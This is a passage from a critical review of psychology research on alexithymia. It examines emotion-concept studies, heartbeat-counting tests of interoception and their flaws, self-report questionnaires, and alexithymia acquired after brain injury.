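In a typical study, people rate how angry, sad and afraid they feel on many occasions or in response to many pictures. If a woman's three ratings always rise and fall together, she is using the words as if they all meant "bad", and her granularity is low. It would be high if she reported mainly anger after an argument and mainly sadness after a farewell. Lee and colleagues pooled 11 datasets and found a correlation of −0.10 between alexithymia and granularity, or about 1% of shared variance. The correlation was −0.09 for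 unpleasant emotions and barely distinguishable from zero for pleasant ones.

Lee and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people with alexithymia have less finely divided emotion concepts. But most of these studies asked people to rate their own feelings. A woman who knows how anger differs from sadness, but can't tell which of them she feels, would also give both similar ratings. Low granularity could therefore come from coarse concepts or from trouble applying good ones to oneself. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate what somebody else feels in a range of situations. If the woman's ratings of anger and sadness differed for another person but not for herself, her concepts would be fine.

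The correlation is also surprisingly small, given that difficulty identifying one's own feelings is part of the definition of alexithymia. Most participants were healthy students, so the correlation could be stronger among people with severe alexithymia.

### Whether the concept comes to mind

Psychologists can test how readily a concept comes to mind by *priming*, in which one item makes a related one easier to process. For instance, people usually recognise "sad" as a word more easily just after reading about a funeral, because the situation has already begun to activate the concept.

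Suslow and Junghanns (2002), in *Impairments of emotion situation priming in alexithymia*, had people read about an emotional situation and then decide whether a string of letters was a real word. As their title indicates, reading about the situation helped the more alexithymic participants less. This would be expected if they had emotion concepts that emotional situations didn't readily activate, but also if their concepts included less knowledge of which situations cause which emotions.

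The study had only 31 participants, and Lee and colleagues report that its high-scoring group averaged 50.6 on the TAS-20, which is too low to count as alexithymia. Other priming experiments don't agree. Swart and colleagues report that an earlier study by Suslow linked difficulty describing feelings with stronger priming for negative words, while another team found weaker priming after angry faces but not after happy ones.

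In *Behavioral and Event-Related Potential Study of Emotion Concept Activation in Young Adults*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of failure in recordings of brain activity. From 701 first-year university students in China, they selected 20 with TAS-20 scores of at least 61 and 17 with low scores. They excluded anyone with notable symptoms of depression or anxiety, so those symptoms are unlikely to explain differences between the groups.

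On each trial, a student saw a face that was a computer blend of 70% emotional expression and 30% neutral. She then had to pick it out from three versions of the face, the other two being milder and more intense. In the first task, the face appeared with an emotional picture that either matched or clashed with its expression. In the second, two words appeared before, alongside or after the face. One was an emotion word that fitted the face and the other was the name of a geometric shape, and the student also had to say which one named an emotion.

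The groups did not differ reliably in their choices in either task. Jia and colleagues also conclude that clear emotion concepts helped both groups, because the average bias towards milder or more intense faces was smaller with words than with pictures. This conclusion is doubtful for several reasons:

- The words and pictures came from two different tasks, so something else about the tasks may have made the difference.
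- The bias they give for pictures, 0.080, is the figure for matching pictures alone. Including the clashing ones brings it down to about 0.04, compared with −0.025 for words.
- The bias was closest to zero when the picture clashed with the face, which is when an emotion concept should have been least help.
- A student who chose the milder face half the time and the more intense one the other half would have an average bias of zero without ever being right.

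The brain recordings did show differences. Jia and colleagues measured the *N400* after the three faces appeared. The N400 is a negative shift in voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something meaningful. It is usually larger when the item is harder to fit with what came before, as when a sentence about coffee ends with the word "dog".

| What accompanied the face | High alexithymia (microvolts) | Low alexithymia (microvolts) | Reliable difference? |
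|---|---|---|---|
| Matching picture | | | No |
| Clashing picture | 1.62 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Word before the face | | | No |
| Word alongside the face | 3.21 | −1.43 | Yes |
| Word after the face | 1.02 | −1.73 | Yes |

A more negative voltage means a larger N400, so the high scorers had a smaller response in three of the five conditions. Jia and colleagues emphasise the condition in which the word came after the face. They think that students then had to use the concept deliberately to choose among the faces, and that the high scorers had difficulty activating it. But the difference was largest when the word and face appeared together, and only that difference would remain significant after a strict correction for five comparisons.

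An N400 can show that two groups processed the same material differently, but not whether someone has a concept. A student might have a small N400 because she didn't activate the concept of fear, because she paid little attention to the word, or because she remembered what the face looked like. Since the N400 tends to grow when things are hard to fit together, a smaller one could even mean that she found the task easier. To show that somebody lacks a concept, researchers need a task that requires it, such as saying what usually causes fear or how fear differs from disgust. The high scorers chose faces about as well as everyone else, and must have known enough to tell an emotion word from the name of a shape. Their results are compatible with a failure to activate concepts, but don't show any gap in what they know.

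### Faces and other people's minds

Several of the studies that Hobson and colleagues cite found that people with alexithymia were worse than others at recognising facial expressions, which would not be expected if their only difficulty were in applying emotion concepts to their own feelings. In some of these studies, the difference was no longer reliable once researchers adjusted for verbal IQ. Verbal ability may therefore explain part of the difficulty, since people usually answer even a test with faces by choosing a word.

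Swart and colleagues also tested how well their students recognised expressions that flash across a neutral face for a small fraction of a second. After training, the students saw 14 of these expressions and chose the emotion for each from a list of seven. Those who had trouble putting feelings into words got 74% right, and the others 89%, a difference of about two faces. The lower-scoring group had done normally with emotional sentences, so they probably knew what the seven emotion words meant but picked up less from the face in the time available. Expressions this brief are unusual in conversation, where a listener can look for longer and hear what the other person is saying.

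The same students read eight short stories about threats or exclusion and answered questions about the characters. Those who found it hard to verbalise feelings did reliably worse on one kind of question, about what a character who understood the situation was feeling. They earned 85% of the available points, and the others earned 95%. They did about as well as the others at saying what the character believed. Swart and colleagues conclude that the impairment is specific to emotions, and suggest that knowing what another person feels may require awareness of one's own feelings.

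The results don't fully support that conclusion. The students with alexithymia did slightly worse on the question about beliefs too, and both groups scored so close to perfect (94% and 99%) that there was little room for a larger difference. The students with alexithymia also did about as well as the others on a harder question about what one character thought another was feeling.

The contrast between the stories and the spoken sentences may be more informative. The students chose from four emotions on a screen for the sentences, but had to produce their own answers for the stories, and raters could give half marks for a partly right answer. Jane also did far better with a list than without one. If the same is true of these students, they know what emotion words mean but have trouble coming up with them, whether the feelings are their own or a character's.

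Working out what others think and feel is often called *theory of mind*. A 2021 review by Pisani and colleagues, summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that alexithymia doesn't generally go with poor theory of mind. The results depended on whether the task involved emotions and on whether it measured accuracy, speed or how readily people thought about mental states. People with alexithymia could therefore still have a narrower problem with understanding others' emotions.

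### Alexithymia and emotional difficulties in autism

Studies have given inconsistent support to the long-standing view that autistic people have trouble recognising emotions. The psychologist Geoffrey Bird, one of the researchers behind the language hypothesis, and several colleagues have argued that alexithymia explains the difficulties, rather than autism itself. If only autistic people who are high in alexithymia, about half of all autistic people, have trouble with emotions, then whether a study finds a deficit will depend on how many of them it happens to recruit.

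The proposal also implies that autistic and non-autistic people with the same level of alexithymia should recognise emotions equally well. In 2013 Cook and colleagues, including Bird, reported that alexithymia, not autism, predicted poor recognition of facial expressions. Bird and others had earlier found the same pattern in brain responses related to empathy. Lee and colleagues cite further work in which alexithymia was more closely related to autistic people's social and emotional difficulties than either the diagnosis or the severity of their autism was.

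These findings suggest that clinicians shouldn't assume an autistic person is bad at reading emotions. It is less clear what causes the difficulty in those who have it. In one study, autistic people with high alexithymia also had lower verbal IQs on average, though this may be because the study included people with intellectual disability. Weak language could have caused both the alexithymia and the poor recognition. An autistic person who didn't notice her own alexithymia could also be wrongly counted as evidence against the proposal. Tests of heartbeat perception in autism are relevant to the same question, but they have problems too.

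If Bird and his colleagues are right, the result counts against the idea that people with alexithymia have sound emotion concepts but fail to apply them to themselves. Their explanation depends on the fact that people with alexithymia tend to have trouble with other people's emotions too.

### Whether the failure is only for oneself

The 1996 study allows a rough estimate of how unusual Jane is. Her TAS-20 score was 2.9 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of −0.26, people as alexithymic as she was should score about three quarters of a standard deviation below average at identifying the emotion a sentence conveys. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in five of them would do at least as well as the average person, and about one in twenty would do at least as well as Jane did on the full Perception of Affect Task. If measurement error has weakened the correlation, people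 like her are even rarer.

But someone can do worse than average on this test and still have emotion concepts. The average person gets 87% right. By the same estimate, somebody as alexithymic as Jane would get about 80% right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven answers. That person would clearly know what sadness, fear and anger are, and would usually recognise the situations that cause them.

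Most people with high alexithymia probably have the basic emotion concepts, but their difficulty isn't limited to their own feelings, because as a group they also do somewhat worse with other people's emotions. It isn't clear whether they do worse because their concepts are coarser or because they activate them less readily. The sentence tasks suggest some weakness in what they know, while the stories and the priming experiment would fit a failure to activate that knowledge.

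These studies are also limited because they mostly rely on a questionnaire to infer that people fail to apply emotion concepts to their own feelings. They do not check whether someone who called herself sad, or said she felt nothing, was right.

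## Heartbeat counting and other tests of perceiving the body

A woman may know what anger is and still not realise she is angry, because she doesn't notice her heart speeding up or her shoulders tightening. Poor perception of her own body would explain how she could have the concept of an emotion but seldom apply it to herself. It would also explain why she might recognise other people's feelings better than her own, since she can see a friend's clenched jaw without relying on sensations from her own body.

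### The interoceptive hypothesis

Brewer, Cook and Bird (2016) went further in *Alexithymia: a general deficit of interoception*, proposing that people with alexithymia have trouble perceiving their bodily states in general, including hunger, tiredness and temperature. Failing to tell anger from fear would then be one instance of a wider problem, and someone with alexithymia should also find it hard to tell whether she was hungry or tired. Other researchers call this the interoceptive hypothesis.

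Part of the argument rests on two brain regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Both are active when people perceive bodily states and when they process their own emotions, and studies have found unusual structure and activity in both regions in people with alexithymia. Brewer and colleagues also cite findings that people high in alexithymia wait longer to seek treatment for a heart attack and use caffeine and alcohol more erratically. They may be missing signals of illness, or of having had too much.

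People also drink to cope with feelings they can't otherwise manage. Lyvers and Thorberg (2023), in *Alexithymia and Alcohol Use*, compared the two explanations in a survey of 337 Australian drinkers aged 18 to 30. Those higher in alexithymia drank more. Low confidence in managing bad moods helped to account for this statistically, but people's reported awareness of their bodies did not, and was unrelated to how much they drank. A one-time survey can't establish causes, but these results don't support the idea that alexithymic people drink too much because they miss the body's warnings.

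In Brewer and colleagues' study, 208 people, 172 of them women, filled in questionnaires online. About half reported a current or past psychiatric diagnosis. The Interoceptive Confusion Questionnaire, which the researchers wrote for the study, has 20 statements, such as "I frequently forget to eat" and "I cannot tell when my muscles are sore or tight". Scores on it had a high correlation, 0.69, with scores on the TAS-20.

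But the answers to the 20 statements are only weakly related to one another. Their internal consistency was 0.53 out of a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Brewer and colleagues advise caution about the result. Several statements concern emotions or closely related states, including being in love, feeling anxious and realising that one is stressed. Others, about being clumsy or staying up late, have little to do with perceiving one's body.

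They therefore relied on a second new questionnaire, which paired each of six emotions with each of twelve bodily states, such as hunger, nausea and feeling hot, and asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the two felt. People with alexithymia gave an average rating of 3.05, and the others 2.22. The correlation between alexithymia and the total similarity score was 0.43. Brewer and colleagues conclude that people with alexithymia confuse emotions with states such as hunger and tiredness.

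The ratings don't establish this. Anger often makes people hot, so someone who says that anger and being hot feel similar needn't be confusing them. The two groups didn't differ reliably in which pairs they found most alike. The people with alexithymia gave higher ratings overall, as they would if they tended to choose higher numbers on any questionnaire. Nobody tested whether they could tell that they were hungry, for instance by asking them several hours after a meal.

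### How heartbeat counting works

No sensor can show whether a woman is sad, but a sensor can count her heartbeats, so researchers can check what she says about them. *Interoceptive accuracy* is how well a person's reports of bodily signals match a measurement of those signals. The usual test of it is heartbeat counting. A person sits quietly and silently counts her heartbeats during several intervals, without taking her pulse, while a sensor records the actual beats. The score for each interval is

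1 − |actual beats − reported beats| / actual beats

and her accuracy is the mean over the intervals. A perfect count scores 1, and a count of zero scores 0. *Interoception, alexithymia, and anxiety among individuals with alcohol use disorder* (2023), for example, used intervals of 25, 35 and 45 seconds.

Suppose Anna and Ben take this test, and both their hearts beat 72 times a minute. Anna feels most of her heartbeats and counts those. Ben feels none of his and counts seconds instead.

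| Interval | Actual beats | Anna reports | Anna's score | Ben reports | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 35 seconds | 42 | 30 | 0.71 | 35 | 0.83 |
| 45 seconds | 54 | 40 | 0.74 | 45 | 0.83 |
| Mean | | | 0.75 | | 0.83 |

Ben gets the higher score without perceiving a single beat. If he knew that a resting heart often beats about 70 times a minute, and counted at that rate, he would score 0.97. His score also depends on his heart rate. If he counted seconds, he would score a perfect 1 at 60 beats a minute but only 0.67 at 90. People who felt no heartbeats could therefore differ widely in "accuracy", and those with slower hearts would tend to look more perceptive.

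Ben's report is fairly accurate because he knows something about hearts in general. Reports of emotion can be right in the same way, as when a man at a funeral says he is sad because he knows that people at funerals usually are. Researchers can compare a heartbeat count with a recording, which they can't do with a report of emotion, but a match doesn't show whether the person felt the heartbeats or estimated their number.

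Researchers have tried several ways to stop people from guessing. *Recognition of others' interoceptive states in those with and without eating disorders* (2024) told participants not to estimate the number of beats. *The Effects of a 3-Week Heartbeat Perception Training on Interoceptive Abilities* (2022) told participants to count only the beats they were sure of sensing. This discourages guessing, but it also lowers the score of a cautious person who half feels many beats and leaves them out. Someone with the same sensations and a looser standard would score higher.

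Another precaution is to have people estimate the length of some intervals in seconds, and adjust their heartbeat scores for how accurate they are. *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* also asked people to estimate their resting heart rate, since someone guessing the count needs to know both how much time has passed and how fast hearts beat. Murphy, Catmur and Bird (2017), in *Alexithymia Is Associated With a Multidomain, Multidimensional Failure of Interoception*, point out that estimating time is still not a fully matched comparison. It doesn't require detecting a faint signal, so it can't correct for how willing people are to count a beat they're unsure of.

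The score also compares only the totals. A person who missed ten real beats and counted ten that didn't happen would get a perfect score. Some researchers avoid this by playing tones and asking people whether the tones coincide with their heartbeats, a question they can't answer just by knowing a typical heart rate. But nearly all the research on alexithymia has used counting.

### Heartbeat counting in people with alexithymia

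Early results supported the hypothesis. In 2011 Herbert and colleagues reported that students with more alexithymia counted their heartbeats less accurately. Shah, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Alexithymia, not autism, is associated with impaired interoception*, found the same association in adults without a psychiatric diagnosis, and in a second sample of autistic and non-autistic adults with similar levels of alexithymia. But Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Interoceptive Impairments Do Not Lie at the Heart of Autism or Alexithymia*, found no such association in a larger group of students or in autistic or non-autistic adults.

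In the table, a negative correlation means that people with more alexithymia tended to be less accurate. The 95% intervals are calculated from the correlations and the sample sizes.

| Study | Participants | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | 155 students | −0.37 | −0.50 to −0.23 |
| Shah and colleagues, first experiment | 38 adults | −0.36 | −0.61 to −0.05 |
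| Shah and colleagues, second experiment | 19 autistic and 19 non-autistic adults | −0.64 | −0.80 to −0.40 |
| Nicholson and colleagues, first experiment | 137 students | 0.01 | −0.16 to 0.18 |
| Nicholson and colleagues, second experiment | 46 autistic adults | 0.08 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| Nicholson and colleagues, second experiment | 48 non-autistic adults | 0.21 | −0.08 to 0.47 |

Shah and colleagues took more care than most to rule out other explanations. Their participants also estimated the length of three intervals in seconds, and in the first experiment this ability was unrelated to heartbeat accuracy. Alexithymia still predicted poor heartbeat counting after they adjusted for time estimation, age, sex, body mass index, depression and anxiety, but 38 people is a small sample for an analysis with so many variables. Average accuracy in the first experiment was 69%, which is lower than Ben's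 score from counting seconds, so a participant of average accuracy would usually have scored higher by counting seconds as he did.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Herbert's and Nicholson's results, because the intervals for their student samples don't overlap. Nicholson and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. For the 137 students, the data were about nine times as likely if alexithymia and accuracy were unrelated as if they were related. For the 48 non-autistic adults, the data were only about twice as likely if the two were unrelated.

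Nicholson and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as holding in four independent subsamples, each large enough to detect the expected link. Two of the four are random halves of the student sample, which add little to the result for all 137 students. The other two had 46 and 48 people, fewer than the 55 the researchers calculated they needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as Herbert's.

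They also scored the task differently, dividing each error by the average of the actual and reported counts instead of by the actual count. Under their formula, Anna's score falls from 0.75 to 0.72, and someone who reports no beats at all scores −1 instead of 0. Their participants' average of about 0.5 therefore doesn't mean they counted less accurately than Shah's participants. The change of formula seems unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship, because people score higher under both formulas the closer their counts are to the actual number. More importantly, Nicholson and colleagues didn't measure body mass index, depression or anxiety, all of which may affect heartbeat counting.

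The second experiment directly tested Bird's proposal that autistic people perceive their bodies poorly only if they have alexithymia. Shah and colleagues had matched their autistic and non-autistic groups for alexithymia and found no difference in accuracy between them, but had not compared autistic people with and without it. Nicholson and colleagues made this comparison and found that the 27 autistic people with high alexithymia had an average accuracy of 0.61, while the 19 with lower alexithymia scores averaged 0.51. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the prediction.

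Two larger investigations from the same year also disagree. Zamariola and colleagues (2018) combined ten studies with 998 participants and found no correlation between alexithymia and heartbeat accuracy. Murphy, Brewer, Hobson and colleagues (2018), in *Is alexithymia characterised by impaired interoception?*, tested 287 people and found the predicted negative relationship, but it was weak and appeared only after they controlled for other variables (ten, according to Lyvers and Thorberg).

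Such adjustments can reveal a real effect. If the more alexithymic people in a sample happened to have slower hearts, and many participants were counting seconds rather than heartbeats, the alexithymic people's scores would be too high. Adjusting for heart rate would correct this. But researchers can choose among many adjustments, so a link that appears only after adjustment is less convincing.

The most comprehensive analysis, *A meta-analysis on the relationship between interoceptive awareness and alexithymia* (Trevisan et al., 2019), pooled 66 independent samples with 7,146 participants. Across all measures combined, people with more alexithymia had slightly worse interoception. However, alexithymia had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on objective tests. Of the 32 studies of accuracy, 28 used heartbeat tasks.

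In *Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia* (2021), by contrast, people with more alexithymia were better at perceiving their heartbeats. Among 182 participants, accuracy and alexithymia shared 29% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. This is nearly as strong as the largest correlation that Shah and colleagues found in the other direction. *Quadratic Relationship Between Alexithymia and Interoceptive Accuracy* (2020) describes a curved relationship. If so, ordinary correlations will understate the relationship, and their direction could depend on how much alexithymia the people in a sample have.

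Supporters of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that heartbeat counting is such a poor test that a missing correlation doesn't count against them. But this also weakens much of their own evidence. If a slow heart or a good guess can produce a high score, Herbert's and Shah's results don't clearly show that people with alexithymia perceive their bodies less accurately. Nicholson and colleagues make the related point that researchers had based the theories almost entirely on this task.

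### Breathing, effort and taste

Even a perfect test of heartbeat perception would cover only one bodily signal, and people who perceive one signal well don't always perceive others well. Murphy, Catmur and Bird therefore invented three tests that didn't involve the heart and gave each to a different group of mostly young adults.

In the first, 44 blindfolded people blew as hard as they could into a device that measures the speed of a breath. They then blew again, aiming for 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the first breath, and estimated what percentage they had reached. Half the time, noise in headphones kept them from hearing their breath. The rest of the time, the noise came from a loudspeaker a metre away, and they could still hear themselves.

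People low in alexithymia were about as accurate whether or not they could hear their breath. Those high in alexithymia were more accurate when they could hear it, and the correlation between alexithymia and the benefit of hearing was 0.35. They seem to have relied more on this external cue. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits the external style of attention that is part of the definition of alexithymia, since someone may perceive her lungs normally but prefer to listen.

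The second test measured how accurately people perceive muscular effort. Each of 52 blindfolded people held out a straight arm while an experimenter hung a bucket of rice from the hand for two seconds. The experimenter then replaced it with an empty bucket and poured in rice at a steady speed until the person said that it weighed the same as the first. People with more alexithymia made larger errors (the correlation between alexithymia and accuracy was −0.30). Each person did only three trials. Without a comparison task, it is hard to tell whether the errors came from perceiving effort, remembering the first weight, or deciding how sure to be before answering.

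For the third test, 36 people tasted pairs of salt solutions and said whether the second was more or less salty than the first. They also compared the brightness of grey squares on a screen, which took as much memory and patience. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, mood, autistic traits and performance with the squares, people with more alexithymia were less sensitive to differences in saltiness, and alexithymia explained a further 11% of the variance in that sensitivity. Alexithymia didn't predict how well people judged the squares.

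This last experiment had the best controls but was the smallest, with eight predictors for 36 people. In all three experiments, the main result was only moderately significant. If no relationship existed, one at least as strong would appear about 2% to 3% of the time. Three such results are encouraging, but other laboratories would need to repeat the experiments with larger groups.

It is also debatable how much taste or the weight of a bucket has to do with emotion. Murphy and colleagues count both as interoception because the signals travel to the insula and anterior cingulate cortex along the same pathways as signals from the inner organs. But people don't usually use taste to recognize their emotions. Poor sensitivity to salt would matter for alexithymia mainly if it reflected a general weakness in perceiving the body, and researchers dispute whether any such general ability exists. *Lacking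 warmth* (2017) reports that alexithymia is related to temperature perception, specifically the perception of warmth.

Results may depend on how strong the sensation is. Counting heartbeats at rest requires close attention to a weak signal, whereas fear or rage can make the heart hard to ignore. *The alexithymic brain* contrasts Herbert's finding with experiments on pain in the inner organs, in which people with alexithymia reacted more strongly than others. It suggests that they may feel the body more when it is highly aroused, or that their attention to bodily signals may not match their perception of them. If so, someone could do badly at heartbeat counting and still feel her heart pounding during a quarrel.

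Evidence from imitation is less direct and weaker. Sowden, Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *The Specificity of the Link Between Alexithymia, Interoception, and Imitation*, tested how well 43 adults could lift one finger while watching a hand on a screen lift a different one. Those with more alexithymia found it easier not to imitate the hand (a correlation of about 0.40), as had people who were bad at heartbeat counting in an earlier study. Sowden and colleagues take this match as support for the interoceptive hypothesis. But two traits can each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same ability and be unrelated to each other, so the result is only weak evidence that alexithymic people perceive their bodies poorly.

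### What people say about their bodies

Questionnaires provide the strongest and most consistent support for the hypothesis. They measure *self-reported interoception*, which is what people say about noticing or understanding their bodily signals. Trevisan and colleagues found that people with more alexithymia rated themselves as less accurate at perceiving their bodies (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.44), even though they weren't reliably less accurate on objective tests.

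In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception and alexithymia*, Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024) pooled 32 studies with 7,819 participants. They analysed each questionnaire separately because earlier work had shown that the questionnaires don't measure the same thing. The table gives some of their results. A positive correlation means that people with more alexithymia tended to score higher on the questionnaire. Five rows show parts of longer questionnaires, two from the Body Perception Questionnaire and three from the Multidimensional Assessment of Interoceptive Awareness (MAIA).

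| Questionnaire or part | What it asks about | Participants | Correlation with alexithymia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interoceptive Confusion Questionnaire | Trouble interpreting states such as hunger | 2,355 | 0.57 |
| Body Perception Questionnaire: reactivity | Bodily symptoms and reactions | 1,347 | 0.36 |
| Body Perception Questionnaire: awareness | Being aware of processes inside the body | 2,107 | −0.05 |
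| Interoceptive Accuracy Scale | Perceiving particular signals accurately | 2,263 | −0.30 |
| MAIA: noticing | Noticing comfortable and uncomfortable sensations | 3,183 | −0.18 |
| MAIA: emotional awareness | Noticing how the body changes with emotion | 3,183 | −0.18 |
| MAIA: trusting | Trusting what the body signals | 3,520 | −0.34 |

People with alexithymia generally say they notice bodily sensations only slightly less often than other people do, and on one questionnaire there was no reliable difference. They are much more likely to say that they find their sensations confusing or don't trust them, and they report more bodily symptoms. If these answers are accurate, they have more trouble understanding their sensations than detecting them.

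But the answers may not be accurate, and questionnaires about the body could agree with the TAS-20 even if alexithymic people perceived their bodies well, for at least two reasons. One is that the questions overlap. Gaggero, Bizzego and colleagues (2021) note in *Clarifying the relationship between alexithymia and subjective interoception* that the first part of the TAS-20 was meant to capture trouble telling emotions from bodily sensations. The Interoceptive Accuracy Scale, in turn, includes anger among the bodily signals that people rate.

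The other reason is self-doubt. Both the TAS-20 and the questionnaires about the body ask people to judge their own abilities, so people who judge themselves harshly will tend to look alexithymic on one and poor at interoception on the other. For example, a man who believes he is bad at knowing himself will probably agree that he is often confused about what emotion he is feeling, and disagree that he can always tell when his heart is beating fast, whether or not he is right about either.

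Van Bael and colleagues' figures suggest that self-doubt may matter more than overlapping questions. The emotional awareness part of the MAIA mentions emotions (one statement is about how the body changes when one is angry), yet it has one of the weakest correlations in the table. Statements in the part on trust, such as "I trust my body sensations", don't mention emotion, but that part's correlation is nearly twice as large.

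*Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia* supports the same conclusion. It measured both how accurately people counted their heartbeats and how well their confidence in their counts matched that accuracy. The match was worse in people with more alexithymia, and it was more closely related to alexithymia than accuracy was. The researchers suggested that people with alexithymia detect their bodily signals well but may lack confidence in what they detect. Their unusual finding on accuracy makes this hard to generalise, but it shows how people could honestly report that they perceive their bodies poorly and be wrong.

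Current distress could also raise both sets of scores. Anxious people tend to score higher on the TAS-20, and anxiety produces the sort of symptoms measured by the reactivity part of the Body Perception Questionnaire, so that part's correlation of 0.36 may partly reflect anxiety. In any case, it would be odd to treat the correlation as evidence of poor perception, because it means that people with alexithymia report *more* bodily symptoms.

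Gaggero and colleagues gave several of these questionnaires to 814 people in Italy, the United States and Singapore. People with more alexithymia rated themselves as worse at perceiving their bodies and as paying less attention to them. These ratings were mainly related to trouble identifying and describing feelings, and only weakly to externally oriented thinking. Van Bael and colleagues found the same pattern. This counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis, that alexithymia is simply a general failure of interoception, because all facets of alexithymia should then depend on interoception. Gaggero and colleagues conclude that poor interoception is a core part of alexithymia, but alexithymia can't be reduced to it.

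### Training people to perceive their bodies

Correlations can't show whether poor perception of the body causes alexithymia. A person who takes little interest in her feelings may also pay little attention to her body, and lose practice at noticing it. If poor perception is the cause, teaching people to perceive their bodies better should make them less alexithymic. *Motivated Cue Integration in Alexithymia* (2019) proposes using techniques for becoming aware of bodily sensations to help people with alexithymia process emotional information. Shah and colleagues thought such training might help only patients with alexithymia, but worried that these patients might perceive their bodies too poorly for it to work.

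A trial would have to solve the problems that affect the correlations, and it would add others. *Quadratic Relationship Between Alexithymia and Interoceptive Accuracy* describes a pilot mindfulness course in which the researchers measured alexithymia with the TAS-20 and accuracy with heartbeat counting. They removed all clocks and watches from the room, which makes it harder to count seconds but doesn't prevent it. *The Effects of a 3-Week Heartbeat Perception Training on Interoceptive Abilities* also measured accuracy with heartbeat counting. Someone who practises this task for weeks may learn roughly how fast her heart beats, which could raise her score even if she feels no more beats than before.

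The TAS-20 has a similar weakness when used in a trial. Participants who have just spent several weeks attending to their bodies may expect to know themselves better, and so be less likely to agree that their feelings puzzle them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare them with people who took an equally convincing course that didn't involve the body. Researchers would also need a perception test that nobody can pass by guessing, such as matching tones to heartbeats, and evidence other than self-report that participants had become better at telling what they felt.

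### What remains of the interoceptive hypothesis

The evidence doesn't establish that alexithymia is a general failure to perceive the body. Heartbeat counting studies don't consistently support this claim, the studies of breathing, effort and taste are promising but small, and self-doubt could explain much of what people report on questionnaires. It is still plausible that poor perception of the body is one of several causes of alexithymia and matters more in some people than in others. This fits with Hobson and colleagues' proposal that there are several routes to alexithymia, including poor language. Such variation between people would also help explain why results differ so much between samples, although random error and a poor test would too.

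People with alexithymia may instead detect their bodily signals normally but interpret them badly. Nicholson and colleagues make this distinction for autistic people, who they think may register a fast heartbeat as well as anyone but still have trouble working out what it means. Jane, who noticed her trembling jaw but did not take it as a sign of emotion, might have scored well on heartbeat counting without being any better able to decide whether she was sad.

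Researchers could test detection and interpretation separately by changing the state of a person's body, then asking whether the person notices the change and what they think it means. Nicholson and colleagues mention a drug that raises heart rate and blood pressure, which makes the heartbeat easier to feel. If people with alexithymia noticed the change as quickly as others did, poor detection would be an unlikely explanation, at least for strong signals. Sowden and colleagues cite a study closer to everyday emotion, in which people with more alexithymia were less accurate at reporting how aroused their bodies were. But reporting arousal doesn't require them to say whether it is fear, anger or excitement.

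## Alexithymia that begins with a brain injury

Some people become alexithymic as adults, after a head wound or a stroke. Researchers call this *acquired* or *organic* alexithymia. It is a sharper test than lifelong alexithymia like Jane's, because a woman who has never been able to say whether she is angry or afraid may never have learned the difference. Someone who told her family for thirty years when she was angry or afraid must have had both concepts and applied them to herself. If she can no longer do so after an accident, it can't be because she never formed the concepts.

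The injury could still have damaged the concepts. To show that a patient still has the concepts but no longer applies them to their own feelings, researchers would have to check that the same patient still knows what emotion words mean and recognises emotions in other people, which few have done.

### How common alexithymia is after a head injury

*Traumatic brain injury* is damage to the brain from an outside force, as in a car crash or a fall. The 2015 review *Alexithymia in Neurological Disease* covers several studies that compared injured patients with other people, including studies by Koponen's, Wood's and Henry's groups and one on suicidal thoughts after head injury. All the studies used the TAS-20 with the cut-off of 61.

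| Study | Injured patients | Comparison group | Alexithymic: injured | Alexithymic: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koponen and colleagues | 54 | 54 healthy people | 31.5% | 14.8% |
| Wood and colleagues | 121 | 52 orthopaedic patients | 57.9% | 15.4% |
| Henry and colleagues | 28 | 31 healthy people | 32.1% | 12.9% |
| Study of suicidal thoughts | 105 | Healthy people | 61% | 6.5% |

In every study, the brain-injured patients were alexithymic at least twice as often as the comparison group, but nobody knows how they would have scored before they were hurt. If 15% of Wood's patients were already alexithymic, the same rate as among the orthopaedic patients, they would make up about a quarter of those who were alexithymic after the injury. The share could be higher, because alexithymic people may be more likely to get hurt. In Lyvers and Thorberg's survey, for example, alexithymic people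 drank more.

Distress is another possible explanation. Of the 17 alexithymic patients in Koponen's study, 15 had a psychiatric disorder, most often an anxiety or personality disorder. Henry's patients were more depressed than the healthy group, and the analysis did not adjust for this. In a study of epilepsy, Bewley and colleagues classed 76% of patients and 14% of healthy people as alexithymic, but the groups' total scores no longer differed reliably once they adjusted for anxiety and depression.

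If damage to a particular part of the brain causes alexithymia, the location of the injury should matter. Koponen and colleagues found no link between alexithymia and the location or severity of the injury. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because head injuries vary greatly in location and extent and often damage nerve fibres throughout the brain, as *Addressing Evidence Linking Secondary Alexithymia to Aberrant Humor Processing* points out. Bullets and shrapnel tend to damage a more limited area.

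### Wounds to the insula and to Broca's area

The Vietnam Head Injury Study has followed American veterans since they came home from the war. About forty years after their injuries, 129 veterans with penetrating head wounds and 33 without head injuries completed the TAS-20. They had no prewar scores because the questionnaire didn't exist yet. But where a piece of metal passes through the brain hardly depends on a soldier's personality, so comparing veterans wounded in different places largely makes up for the missing scores.

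In *Acquired alexithymia following damage to the anterior insula*, Hogeveen, Bird and colleagues (2016) tested whether damage to the anterior insula makes people more alexithymic, as the interoceptive hypothesis predicts. Veterans who had lost more than 15% of this region scored higher for alexithymia than those with less damage there, those with none, and those without a head injury. The extent of insula damage still predicted alexithymia after the researchers adjusted for total brain damage and for damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, the other region central to the hypothesis.

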